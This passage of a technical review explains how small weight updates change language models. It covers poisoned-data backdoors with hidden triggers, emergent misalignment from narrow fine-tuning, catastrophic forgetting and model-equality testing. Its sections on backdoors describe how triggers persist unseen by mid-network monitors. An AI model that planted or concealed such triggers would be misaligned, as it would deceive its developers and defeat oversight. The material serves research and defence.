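Without clean examples, the smallest weight change that fits the data ties nearly all of the trait to the task, which never comes up in conversation. Clean examples rule that solution out, so only the name can explain the trait. The last row shows why a minimum number of poisoned examples is still necessary. The full formula counts each clean example as only a fraction of an example when the clean examples are less like the poisoned ones.

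The formula's constants were chosen freely, so the closeness of 0.76 to the measured 72% doesn't confirm it. The formula also implies that v can't exceed 0.03 without clean examples, but Gemma-3-4b-it learned the German backdoor from about 50,000 poisoned lists alone. Nor does the formula have a term for the training algorithm, which affected the result. Gemma never answered Michael in German when it was trained with plain gradient descent instead of the usual adaptive method.

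Souly and colleagues found that the amount of clean data made little difference, but Clarke and colleagues' backdoor required clean data. The results are compatible because the poisoned documents in the earlier study were enough to teach the behaviour, while Clarke and colleagues' lists left its cause ambiguous. The same 5,000 lists left one copy of a model with no sign of the trait and gave another a backdoor, so a developer can't establish that a batch of data is harmless by fine-tuning a model on that batch alone. Clarke and colleagues didn't measure how far apart the two copies' weights were.

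### The path of a trigger through a network

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traces in some detail how a trigger's effect reaches the output of Gaperon-8B, a language model with 32 layers. The model's developers planted a harmless backdoor during its initial training. Three Latin words, which the model reads as nine tokens, switch its output from English to French. The trigger worked 98.9% of the time in the paper's tests.

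To find the parts responsible, the researchers ran the model once with the trigger and once with noise in its place. They then copied one component's activations from the first run into the second and measured how much of the preference for French returned. This method, called activation patching, tests whether a component affects the output, not just whether its activity changes when the trigger appears.

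The path has three stages. In layers 3 to 7, attention heads, which move information between tokens, gather the trigger into the last token's position. No single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect. The signal then passes through the middle layers, where no single component consistently strengthens it. In the last layer, a block of hidden units turns the signal into higher logits for French words, and this block accounts for about 63% of the effect.

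The researchers trained simple classifiers to tell French from English using the model's activations. These recognised natural French text at every layer, but on triggered text they indicated English through most of the middle and later layers, and French only at the very end. Disrupting the last token's position at any single layer still stopped the switch to French, so the layers where the classifiers indicated English also carried the trigger's signal, in a form the classifiers couldn't detect.

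Kulumba and colleagues describe this form as perpendicular to the direction that usually separates French from English in the model. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the path itself, because that direction is not stable in the layers where the signal is best hidden. Either way, a monitor that checks the middle of a network for signs of the planted behaviour can miss it completely.

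The trigger also worked with its three words in a different order. Five of the six possible orders worked at least 96% of the time, and the sixth, a full reversal, worked 69.8% of the time. When the nine tokens were scrambled across the words, the model preferred French on only 12% of prompts.

These findings come from one model and one trigger, and other backdoors leave more visible traces. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025) reports that the trigger drew attention away from the meaningful words in backdoored text classifiers. In one film review, an attention head that normally focused on "brilliant" focused on the trigger word "entirely" instead.

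Gaperon-8B has a second trigger, meant to switch its output to German, but its effects were too inconsistent to trace. Kulumba and colleagues attribute this to the small share of German in the model's training data, which they estimate at less than 1%. The French trigger feeds into the same last-layer units that the model uses for natural French, so the backdoor mainly connects the trigger to an ability the model already had.

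## Small updates that bring out behaviour the network could already produce

The backdoor in Gaperon-8B brings out an existing ability only when its trigger is present, but other updates can do so on every input. A trained network can produce many behaviours, and small differences between logits often determine which one appears. A small update can therefore change what a model does across many tasks without teaching it anything new.

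### Selecting a behaviour versus learning one

Suppose a language model solves 90% of school mathematics problems when it writes out its steps, but only 60% when it answers immediately. On each problem it has a 30% chance of writing out the steps, so its overall accuracy is 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 60% = 69%. An update then adds 2 to the logit for the word that begins a worked solution. This multiplies the odds of writing out the steps by e², or about 7.4, so the chance rises from 30% to 76% and overall accuracy rises to 83%. The whole gain comes from using the better method more often, since the model's accuracy with each method is unchanged.

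Selecting an existing behaviour takes much less information than learning a new one. Picking one of 1,000 existing behaviours takes about 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Teaching a network the answers to 1,000 unrelated yes-or-no questions that it can only guess at takes about 1,000 bits, because the update has to store every answer. An update too small to hold a skill can still improve a model's performance if the model already has that skill.

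### Steering a model with 13 numbers

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested how small a useful update can be. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7.6 billion weights, by reinforcement learning on GSM8K, rewarding only correct final answers. Training 13 numbers raised its accuracy from 76% to 91%, and training 120 raised it to 95%. The 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, the size of 26 letters of plain text, which is too little to describe a method for solving mathematics problems.

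Their technique, TinyLoRA, breaks each weight matrix into pairs of patterns. Each pair consists of an input pattern that the matrix responds to and the output pattern that it produces in response. TinyLoRA keeps the two strongest pairs and calculates the update

ΔW = UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ.

Here V contains the input patterns, U contains the output patterns, and Σ contains their strengths. Each P is a fixed 2 × 2 matrix of random numbers, and training adjusts only v₁, v₂ and so on. The update measures how much of each input pattern is present, mixes the two measurements, and adds the output patterns in new proportions. The update can't make a matrix respond to a new input pattern. Many matrices share the trained numbers, so each number affects many parts of the model.

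A weight update can be long even if it has low rank or comes from training only a few numbers. In a simplified version with one pair per matrix and P set to 1, a pair of strength 50 and a trained number of 0.1 give an update of length 5. Raising the trained number to 1 increases the length to 50.

Supervised fine-tuning did much worse with so few numbers, reaching 83% with 13 and 84% with 120. It needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. Morris and colleagues suggest this is because supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce every word of an example solution, including wording irrelevant to getting the answer right. In reinforcement learning, the model made four attempts at each problem, and each attempt was either right or wrong, so the rewards carried at most four bits per problem in each pass through the data. The model also wrote the attempts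 itself, so training could only reinforce methods it already sometimes used.

A tiny update also has little room to memorise the training problems. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, prove a guarantee based on the size of the update. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the model attempts each problem many times, then with 95% confidence its average score on new problems of the same kind is below its training score by at most about

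√((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln 40) / 2m),

where C is the size of the update in bits and m is the number of training problems. For 13 numbers of 16 bits each and GSM8K's 7,500 problems, the limit is 0.10, or 10 percentage points. For 3 million such numbers, about the smallest ordinary LoRA update for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the limit is 47, which guarantees nothing.

The same work extends tiny updates beyond mathematics to programming, general knowledge and database queries. The researchers first trained models with ordinary LoRA updates, then trained tiny updates to imitate them. The tiny updates kept 84% to 97% of the performance of the ordinary updates, although those took up on average 14,796 times as much space when compressed.

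### How much of the gain is reasoning

The rise from 76% to 91% probably overstates how much better the model became at mathematics. In another experiment, which used different training data and took its baseline from an earlier study, the model scored 88.2% on GSM8K before training, and training 13 numbers raised this only to 91.8%. The two baselines differ by 12 points for the same model, which suggests that much of the larger gain came from factors such as the prompt or the answer format.

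The gains in that second experiment were larger on harder tests. The model's score on MATH500 rose from 64.6% to 74.6%, and its average over six tests rose from 40.3% to 50.1%. Training all 7.6 billion weights raised the average to 55.2%, so training 13 numbers produced about two thirds of the full gain.

Morris and colleagues theorize that the model already had the necessary knowledge and only its style had to change, for instance towards longer answers. Style and reasoning are hard to separate here, because a model that writes out more steps may also solve more problems. Larger models needed fewer trained parameters to nearly match full training, which fits the theory if larger models already have more abilities. Llama models needed about ten times as many as Qwen models, possibly because Qwen's initial training included similar problems.

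### Random changes that improve a model

If useful behaviours are easy to bring out, even a random weight change might sometimes do it. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added random noise with a standard deviation (σ) of 0.001 to every weight of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In a model with 7.6 billion weights, this noise typically changes each weight by only about 0.001 but moves the full set of weights a Euclidean distance of about 87.

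In the smallest model, none of 500 random weight changes matched or beat the original's score on GSM8K, and only 8% did on Countdown, a number puzzle. In the largest model, 64% did on GSM8K and 60% on Countdown. About half would be expected to by chance if the changes had no real effect, so these figures mainly show that random changes do little harm to large models. The share of changes that raised accuracy by at least 5% also grew with model size, which is better evidence that some of them helped.

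The improved models were mostly specialists, since the changes that helped most on one task tended to hurt performance on others. Gan and Isola ranked 500 altered models on seven tasks, including mathematics, programming, story writing and chemistry, and calculated 1 minus the average correlation between the rankings. This measure is 0 if the rankings are identical and 1 if they are unrelated. It rose steadily with model size, so in larger models, success on one task was a weaker predictor of success on another.

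These results seem to conflict with the view that random nearby weights behave alike. A random change moves any particular output much less than a chosen one, but a single flipped token can still redirect a whole solution. A model's gains and losses on different tasks can also cancel out. If one change adds 5 points on arithmetic and removes 5 on chemistry, the average stays the same. Gan and Isola make a similar point about flat minima, regions where training error hardly changes as the weights move. Error averaged over all the training data can be flat even where performance on individual tasks rises and falls sharply.

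An experiment with a much smaller network suggests where the variety comes from. Gan and Isola trained it to predict how a curve continues, then made 1,000 random weight changes and tested it on a straight line:

| Initial training | Effect of the random changes |
|---|---|
| None | Predictions barely changed |
| Several kinds of curve | Predictions followed many of the shapes seen in training |
| Straight lines only | Predictions stayed close to the correct line |

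The random changes produced a useful range of behaviours only when training had already supplied one.

To exploit this variety, Gan and Isola tested up to 5,000 random changes on 200 examples of a task, kept the best 50, and chose each answer by a vote among the resulting models. Identifying one change out of 5,000 takes about 12 bits. The method often matched standard reinforcement learning, but Gan and Isola caution that some of the gain comes from formatting. It raised a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K to 86.7%. Of that, 12.3 percentage points came from problems the original model had got wrong, and 19.0 came from problems it had solved but answered in a format the checker rejected.

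Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains without changing the model's weights. They added a fixed random number to the logit of each token in its vocabulary. Each set of random numbers made some tokens more likely and others less likely throughout every answer. They then selected the best sets and took a vote, as before.

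On MATH-500, this raised the score of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct from 63.3% to 81.3%. Random weight changes gave 74.7% with the same number of candidates and 80.7% with five times as many. In a matched comparison across 28 model-task combinations, the two methods were statistically indistinguishable in 22, and each was better in three.

Dufour and colleagues attribute the gains to varied answers, selection and voting, though they don't rule out useful structure in the nearby weights. Their result weakens the claim that large models are surrounded by special expert models. It is also further evidence that the models already had the abilities, because a fixed preference for certain words can't contain a method for solving mathematics problems.

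### Broad misbehaviour after narrow training

A small update can also bring out unwanted behaviour. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow set of harmful examples starts to misbehave in unrelated conversations. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) studied this in Qwen2.5-32B. Drake and Eberstadt trained the model on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, with no mention of the security flaws. They then asked it eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, and used another language model to judge 800 answers from each trained version.

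Broad misbehaviour was less common with higher-rank updates. The share of misaligned answers was 10.4% at rank 1, 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64. When Drake and Eberstadt trained all the weights on the same data, the share was 0.3% across four runs, compared with 3.4% for rank 32.

They suggest that a low-rank update has too little capacity to encode insecure coding as a separate skill, so training instead strengthens the model's existing general tendency to misbehave, which makes insecure code more likely. As in the experiments where clean data created a backdoor, training favours the smallest change that fits the examples. A higher-rank update has enough capacity to encode the narrow skill without strengthening the general tendency.

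Two experiments support the idea that the tendency already existed. Drake and Eberstadt found a direction in the model's activations that separates misaligned answers from aligned ones. Adding it to the activations of a model that had never trained on insecure code produced misaligned answers 2.8% of the time, compared with 1.1% for random directions. In the second experiment, they kept the insecure code but presented it as part of a legitimate security exercise. Broad misbehaviour at rank 32 fell from about 5% to zero in all three runs.

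The link with rank itself is much less certain, because it depends on the learning rate:

| Learning rate | Misaligned answers at rank 1 | Misaligned answers at rank 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 0% | 5.1% |
| 0.00001 | 10.4% | 1.3% |
| 0.00003 | 3.8% | 0.6% |

At the lowest learning rate the order reverses, because the rank-1 update hadn't learned the coding task at all. Every rank-64 update also fitted the training examples better than every rank-1 update. From the worst fit to the best, the six rates of broad misbehaviour were 0%, 10.4%, 3.8%, 5.1%, 1.3% and 0.6%. Broad misbehaviour may therefore appear early in learning and mostly fade as the model learns the narrow task more precisely, so Drake and Eberstadt describe the pattern as a combined effect of rank and learning rate. But fit can't explain everything, since training all the weights gave a worse fit than LoRA at rank 32 and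 still caused almost no broad misbehaviour.

The comparison between ranks also uses only one run per rank. When Drake and Eberstadt repeated the rank-32 training with five random seeds, the share of misaligned answers ranged from 0.1% to 5.5%, so the gap between ranks 8 and 32 could easily be due to chance. The pattern didn't appear in the 14-billion- and 7-billion-parameter models, where the share stayed at or below about 2% at every rank.

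A higher-capacity update does not always prevent broad misbehaviour either. After training on openly harmful medical advice, Qwen2.5-32B gave misaligned answers about 22% of the time when all its weights could change, and 25% to 28% of the time with LoRA.

How far the weights moved didn't explain the results either. Drake and Eberstadt trained all the weights on insecure code again, with a penalty for moving away from their original values. The strongest penalties eliminated the narrow coding behaviour, but broad misbehaviour never rose above 1.1%. Keeping the weights closer to their original values therefore didn't make the update behave like a low-rank one.

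Giordani (2025) argues instead, in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, that narrow training wears away earlier safety training and lets the base model's behaviour return. He compared three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and found that the base model and the version trained on insecure code assigned similar probabilities to a harmful answer, while the safety-trained version assigned it a much lower one.

Drake and Eberstadt's measurements suggest that this erosion isn't enough by itself to cause misbehaviour. In their safety-trained models, training on secure code moved the activations back towards the base model's about as consistently as training on insecure code did, but it caused almost no misbehaviour. Both accounts still treat the misbehaviour as something the model could already produce. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) further support this view in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*.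 They could use a model's activations before narrow training to predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards.

The spread of misbehaviour depends on what the model is asked to do. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) trained models on harmful answers from one of 12 combinations of topic and task, such as medical advice or summaries of financial texts. Misbehaviour spread more readily to the same task on a different topic than to a different task on the same topic. Someone who tests a medical-advice model only on medical questions could therefore miss harmful financial advice.

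The misbehaviour was also easy to reverse. Further training on good answers from almost any of the 12 combinations brought it close to zero, even when the topic and task differed from those that had caused it.

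## What fine-tuning makes a network forget

Fine-tuning can remove abilities as well as bring them out. Training a network on something new can make it lose an earlier ability, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this in 1989, as "catastrophic interference", in networks that learned one task after another. It happens because a network uses the same weights for many inputs, so a change that corrects the output for one input usually changes the outputs for others.

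### Overlap between old and new inputs

Suppose a model multiplies its two inputs by the weights (1, 0) and adds the results. It correctly gives 1 for an old input, (1, 1), but it also gives 1 for a new input, (1, 0.5), where the right answer is 3.

Each weight's slope is the input number it multiplies, so gradient descent on the new example changes the weights by some multiple c of (1, 0.5). The new output rises by c × (1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 1.25c. The old output rises by c × (1 × 1 + 1 × 0.5) = 1.5c, where 1.5 is the overlap, or dot product, of the two inputs. The new output reaches the right answer when c = 1.6, which raises the old output by 2.4. The output for an input that has no overlap with the new one, such as (1, −2), would not change.

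This is the shortest update that fits the new example, but a longer one fits it equally well:

| | Shortest update | Longer update |
|---|---|---|
| Change to the weights | (1.6, 0.8) | (4, −4) |
| Length of the change | 1.79 | 5.66 |
| Output for the new input (should be 3) | 3 | 3 |
| Output for the old input (should be 1) | 3.4 | 1 |

The longer update moves the weights about three times as far but leaves the output for the old input unchanged, because the effects of the two weight changes cancel on that input. Gradient descent on the new example alone can't produce this update, since every step is a multiple of (1, 0.5).

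In a deep network, a small training step on a new example changes the output for an old example in proportion to the dot product of the two outputs' gradients, rather than of the two inputs as in a linear model. These gradient dot products make up the neural tangent kernel, which Thang Doan and colleagues used in 2021 to analyse forgetting.

### KL divergence as a predictor

Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a measurement that would predict how much a model forgets, regardless of the training method. They began by comparing supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. They trained the language model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or using software tools, and measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks. They also trained OpenVLA, a robot-control model with 7 billion parameters, to pick up a can, then tested whether it could still open and close drawers.

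For each task, researchers trained many versions of a model with different settings so that they could compare versions that had learned the new task equally well. Reinforcement learning left earlier abilities almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning damaged them, most severely when the new task was mathematics.

Finding the cause took far more runs than is practical with large models, so the researchers used their small image network, which had first learned from 500 images of clothing and 500 of digits. When shown a digit, the network answered with a digit, and its answer counted as correct if both were even or both were odd. Two networks could therefore both score perfectly on digits and still give very different answers.

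With about 500 runs of further training on digits per method, including checkpoints saved during training, they fitted a curve to predict the lost clothing accuracy from each of several measures. R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for:

| Measure | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence from base to fine-tuned network | 0.96 |
| KL divergence from fine-tuned to base network | 0.93 |
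| Total variation | 0.80 |
| Change in activations (two measures) | 0.52 and 0.55 |
| Fisher-weighted weight distance | 0.58 |
| Spectral norm of the weight change (its largest stretching effect) | 0.58 |
| Sum of absolute weight changes | 0.34 |

The KL divergence and total variation figures use only inputs for the new task, so a developer can calculate them without old data. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the weaker fit for language models, an R² of 0.71, to noise in their estimates. They didn't publish a matching comparison of weight measures for those models, so the strongest evidence against weight distance as a predictor of forgetting comes from a tiny network with two tasks.

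They also tested the idea that reinforcement learning forgets less because it changes fewer weights. The apparently unchanged weights were an artefact of the BF16 format. When they trained in 32-bit numbers, the models performed the same, but the weight changes were no longer sparse.

### Why reinforcement learning stays close to the base model

Reinforcement learning samples the model's own answers and makes the good ones more likely. Suppose a network is shown a 4, and any even digit counts as a correct answer. The base network gives "4" a probability of 0.4, "0" a probability of 0.1, and the odd digits 0.5 in total. Keeping only the correct answers in their existing proportions gives 0.8 for "4" and 0.2 for "0". The KL divergence from this new distribution to the base is ln 2, or 0.69. Supervised training that labels every even digit "0" produces equally correct answers, but the divergence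 is ln 10, or 2.30.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, reinforcement learning converges to the correct solution with the smallest KL divergence from the base network. Real networks don't meet all the conditions of the proof, so an experiment provides better support. They calculated the labels that would solve the digit task with the least divergence, then used them for supervised fine-tuning. This network forgot even less than those trained by reinforcement learning. How much a network forgets therefore seems to depend more on the answers it learns to give than on the algorithm used to teach them.

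In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models of up to 8 billion parameters. Many reinforcement-learning methods include an explicit penalty on KL divergence, but removing it made little difference, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. Supervised fine-tuning also caused much less forgetting when the model generated fresh training answers at the start of each pass through the data, but generating them only once, before training, wasn't enough.

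Their simulation with bell curves suggests that this advantage depends on the starting model. When one curve had to cover both old and new knowledge, the model lost slightly more of its old knowledge with the objective that corresponds to reinforcement learning than with the supervised one, 0.70 against 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the model had a separate curve for each, it lost 0.12 with the supervised objective, while the reinforcement learning objective left the old curve largely intact. Chen and colleagues argue that real language models resemble the second case.

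### When KL divergence fails to predict forgetting

Both updates to the linear model give 3 for the new input, but only one changes the output for the old input. Comparing outputs on the new input therefore can't reveal which update causes forgetting. KL divergence on the new task can predict forgetting only if the updates that training finds tend to affect old and new inputs together.

*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* tested the prediction on two language models that learned facts from synthetic news stories or biomedical documents. For the news stories, the correlation between KL divergence and lost skill in mathematics or instruction following ranged from 0.22 to 0.54. For the biomedical documents, three of the four correlations were negative, between −0.40 and −0.55. Each correlation was based on only six points, so it would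 have to exceed about 0.81 in magnitude to be statistically distinguishable from zero. The results therefore neither confirm nor refute the prediction.

In the same experiments, the more a skill had improved during the model's post-training, the more it usually declined when the model learned new documents. The correlation was between 0.83 and 0.98 for three models and 0.56 for a fourth. Instruction following, mathematics and programming declined most, which suggests that fine-tuning partly returns a model to its state before post-training.

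Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue that the KL divergence that matters is the one on old tasks. They prove that the average score on an old task can change by at most

B √(HK / 2),

where B is the range of possible scores, H is the maximum number of tokens in an answer, and K is the average KL divergence per token from the old model to the new one, measured on answers the old model writes. With scores from 0 to 1 and answers of up to 100 tokens, a K of 0.0001 limits the change to 0.07. A K of 0.01 limits it only to 0.71, so the guarantee is useful only for very small divergences. KL divergence on the new task can stand in for K only when the two tasks are similar enough.

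Luo and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train vision-language models on a sequence of five recent tasks, including navigation, medical questions and financial charts, and the models forgot the earlier tasks. The usual KL penalty, calculated on the current task, didn't prevent the forgetting and made new tasks harder to learn. Luo and colleagues suspect that earlier studies found little forgetting because they used older benchmarks, which the models may have seen in pre-training. Their test also differs from Shenfeld and colleagues' test because it covers skills the model has only just learned instead of its established general abilities.

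### Predicting whether one fact will survive

A developer can't tell from a benchmark average whether a model will still know a particular fact after fine-tuning. In *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, Su and Zhang (2026) tried to determine this from measurements made before the main test runs. In one set of experiments, they taught language models 320 invented facts, trained them on 128 new ones, and tracked 64 of the original facts. They counted a fact as forgotten if a wrong answer scored higher than the correct one.

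They nudged the weights in eight directions and measured how each margin responded. The first-order formula then predicted the effects of other nudges, with correlations of 0.974 to 0.998 in models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. But five predictions they based on it about actual forgetting failed. In the smallest model, forgetting a fact took a weight change about 18 times as large as the largest change they had tested the formula on.

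Limiting the risk of forgetting worked better than predicting its course. The order of the training examples is random, so a fact's margin varies around the path it takes in one reference run. Let a be the smallest distance between that path and a threshold just above zero, and let R measure how far changing slopes could move the margin during the run. If R is less than a, the linear approximation has at most this probability of crossing the threshold:

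exp( −(a − R)² / (2(V + c(a − R)/3)) ).

The total variance of the random steps is at most V, and no single step is larger than c. If the slopes stay constant, R = 0, and with a = 1, V = 0.1 and c = 0.1 the probability is at most 2.4%. If R = 0.4 instead, the bound rises to 22%.

Su and Zhang certified a fact as safe if its limit was below 5%, then checked the result in 112 combinations of model, data, learning rate and random seed. When they ignored R, they certified 81% of the facts, but the limit failed in 14 combinations. All 34 facts on which it failed had an R at least as large as a. Including R reduced the share of certified facts to 24%, and the models forgot none of these in 34,256 checks.

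The researchers noticed the role of R only after seeing some of the results, and their later confirmatory tests included only three cases where the simpler limit failed. The tests also covered only 40 or 80 steps of plain gradient descent. Under Adam, a common adaptive training method, the margins stopped responding in proportion to the nudges after about ten steps. A first-order calculation can identify some facts that are safe, but most of the facts it can't certify survive too.

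### Keeping important weights in place

Elastic weight consolidation, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, discourages changes to the weights that matter most for old tasks. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (2025) gives the quantity that training minimises as

new-task error + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ,old)².

Here θᵢ,old is the value of weight i after the old task, and Fᵢ is its diagonal entry in the Fisher information matrix, calculated on old data. The penalty for changing a weight grows with Fᵢ and is zero when Fᵢ is zero. λ controls how strongly the old task counts.

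If the old input in the linear model were (1, 0), the two Fisher entries would be proportional to 1 and 0. The penalty would then favour the update (0, 4), which fits the new input and leaves the old output at 1. With the actual old input, (1, 1), the entries are equal, so the penalty can only shorten the update (1.6, 0.8). Halving that update gives outputs of 2 for the new input and 2.2 for the old one, so the model both learns and forgets half as much. A penalty using the full Fisher matrix would favour (4, −4), which fits the new input without changing the old output, but the full matrix is impractical for a big network.

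*Fishers for Free?* (2025) found that even the diagonal version worked significantly better than penalising all weights equally in three kinds of continual-learning test. An approximation built from squared gradients that the training algorithm already stores did slightly better. For language models, the old data may be unavailable, so developers have to choose a substitute. *Full-Parameter Continual Pretraining of Gemma2* (2025) used MMLU questions to estimate which of Gemma 2's weights to protect.

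A penalty on weight changes can also block useful learning. Huang, Cheng and Wang (2025), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Forgetting-aware Pruning*, compared several methods on Llama 3 8B. The table gives results for training on Winogrande, a fill-in-the-blank test, with general ability averaged over four other benchmarks:

| Method | Winogrande | General ability |
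|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 51.9% | 62.0% |
| Full fine-tuning | 82.0% | 17.1% |
| Full fine-tuning with a penalty on absolute weight changes | 73.7% | 59.0% |
| LoRA | 81.0% | 61.4% |
| Full fine-tuning, then removing part of the weight difference | 82.4% | 61.8% |

The drop to 17.1% includes a score of zero in programming. Shenfeld and colleagues warn that a benchmark score can fall because a model's answer format changed, even if its ability did not, so some of this drop may be superficial.

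The method in the last row undoes selected weight changes after training. Huang and colleagues first tried keeping only the largest changes. On two other tasks, they could discard 90% of the weight difference with little effect on the new skill, but serious forgetting remained. They then scored each change as

|ΔW| − average|W| × |ΔW| / |W|,

where W is the base weight and ΔW is its change, and kept the changes with the highest scores. With an average weight size of 0.02, a change of 0.001 scores 0.0008 if the base weight is 0.1, and −0.001 if the base weight is 0.01. The score therefore favours large changes to weights that were already large. Its success suggests that the choice of which weights to change matters more than the number of changes.

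### Keeping outputs in place

A KL penalty discourages changes in the model's output probabilities but lets the weights move freely. Training minimises the new-task error plus β times the KL divergence between the fine-tuned and base models, where β sets the strength of the penalty. The effect depends on which inputs are used to compute the penalty. In the linear model, penalising changes on the old input would give the update (4, −4), whereas penalising changes on the new input would only hinder learning the new task.

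A language model can usually choose among many acceptable answers, so a penalty on new inputs can still help by steering it towards those the base model already favours. Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, using Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They trained LoRA updates on 1,000 examples of one of five writing tasks, such as simplifying a text or generating a headline. Some runs also used replay, which mixes old or similar data into training. The replay data were ordinary web texts because the models' original training data weren't public.

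| Web texts per new example | Strength of KL penalty (β) | Points lost on general tests | Points gained on the new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 15.4 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 0.001 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 0 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 2.0 | 2.7 |

A strong penalty prevented forgetting but also most of the learning. Replay combined with a weak penalty kept the full gain and removed more than four fifths of the loss. Without either remedy, the 14-billion-parameter model fell to 47.4 points on the general tests, below the 48.1 that the 1.5-billion-parameter model had scored before fine-tuning. The LoRA updates contained fewer than 0.5% as many numbers as the models they altered.

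KL penalties don't always work this well. In the experiments on learning from documents, fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on news stories lowered its mathematics score from 49.9% to 24.5%. A penalty with a β of 0.1, calculated on those stories, reduced this drop by only three points. A lower learning rate kept the score at 45.2%, but the model then answered 36.3% of questions about the news correctly instead of 40.9%.

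*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* instead uses KL divergence as the only training objective. A frozen copy of the model reads the beginning of a document and predicts the next sentence. The trained copy sees only that sentence and learns to match those predictions, so it has to store the missing context in its weights. This raised the news score to 44.2% and kept the mathematics score at 44.3%.

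### Replaying old data

Replay puts old examples back into the training data, so forgetting them raises the training error. It does not limit how far the weights can move. In the linear model, (4, −4) is the only update that fits both the old and the new example, so training on both leads to it.

Models can generate their own replay texts before fine-tuning, instead of reusing real old data. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Forgetting in Language Models*. Given only the marker that opens a text, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct wrote passages resembling scientific abstracts, stories and computer code. The researchers then trained it to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, with a KL penalty on these passages. The penalty almost eliminated forgetting on three knowledge tests.

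The KL penalty worked equally well on text from another model's training data, but training Llama to predict that text word for word caused more forgetting than using no replay. Marek and colleagues suggest that this was because the model had to learn another new kind of text, whereas the KL penalty only penalized changes to its existing predictions. Riemer and colleagues reduced forgetting with ordinary training on web text, so the outcome probably depends on how closely the substitute text resembles what the model originally learned.

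The two groups also found different effects of model size. When nothing was done to prevent it, forgetting grew from 9.3 points in Riemer and colleagues' smallest model to 20.9 in their largest, though they used one learning rate for every size. In Marek and colleagues' experiments, larger models forgot less than smaller ones that had reached the same error in pre-training. Results for LoRA also varied between studies. It preserved general ability in Huang and colleagues' tests but failed badly in Riemer and colleagues'. In a 205-million-parameter model, Marek and colleagues found that it learned less and forgot more than full fine-tuning.

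Replay can't help if no set of weights meets every requirement. If the linear model also had to keep giving 1 for the input (1, 0), its two weights couldn't satisfy all three requirements. Marek and colleagues found a similar limit in small language models that learned Spanish after training mainly on English. A model pre-trained on 20 tokens per parameter improved in Spanish without getting worse in English. One pre-trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter had little spare capacity. It could improve in Spanish only by getting worse in English, even with a KL penalty on self-generated text.

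## Comparing two models by testing them

Rounding, triggers, narrow training and forgetting can all change a model's decisions. A tester can look for these changes by giving the base model and its altered copy the same inputs. This works well for differences that appear often on the chosen inputs, but it provides little evidence about rare ones unless the tester has some idea which inputs might reveal them.

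### Measuring self-disagreement first

The tester first chooses the inputs on which agreement matters, such as last month's loan applications. The tester then runs each model on them several times and measures how often its outputs change between runs. Differences between the two models' outputs are evidence of a real difference only where they occur more often than these changes.

Suppose a model draws its answers at random and answers yes to some question 70% of the time. Two of its runs agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, so it disagrees with itself 42% of the time. An identical copy would disagree with it just as often. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, correct for this by calculating

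agreement within A + agreement within B − 2 × agreement between A and B.

The test adds the rates at which each model agrees with itself, then subtracts twice the rate at which the two models agree with each other. For the identical copy, this gives 0.58 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.58 = 0. A copy that answers yes half the time agrees with itself and with the original 50% of the time, which gives 0.58 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.08. For longer answers, the test counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. To check whether chance could explain the difference, the tester shuffles the answers between the models many times and counts how often the shuffled groups differ as much as the real ones.

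With 25 prompts and about 10 answers per prompt, this test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting a rounded or watermarked model. It also detected a Llama 3 model more than half the time after only 42 steps of fine-tuning, even when the training data were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. However, *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that the test's chance of detecting rounding in smaller models stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, the rate of false alarms.

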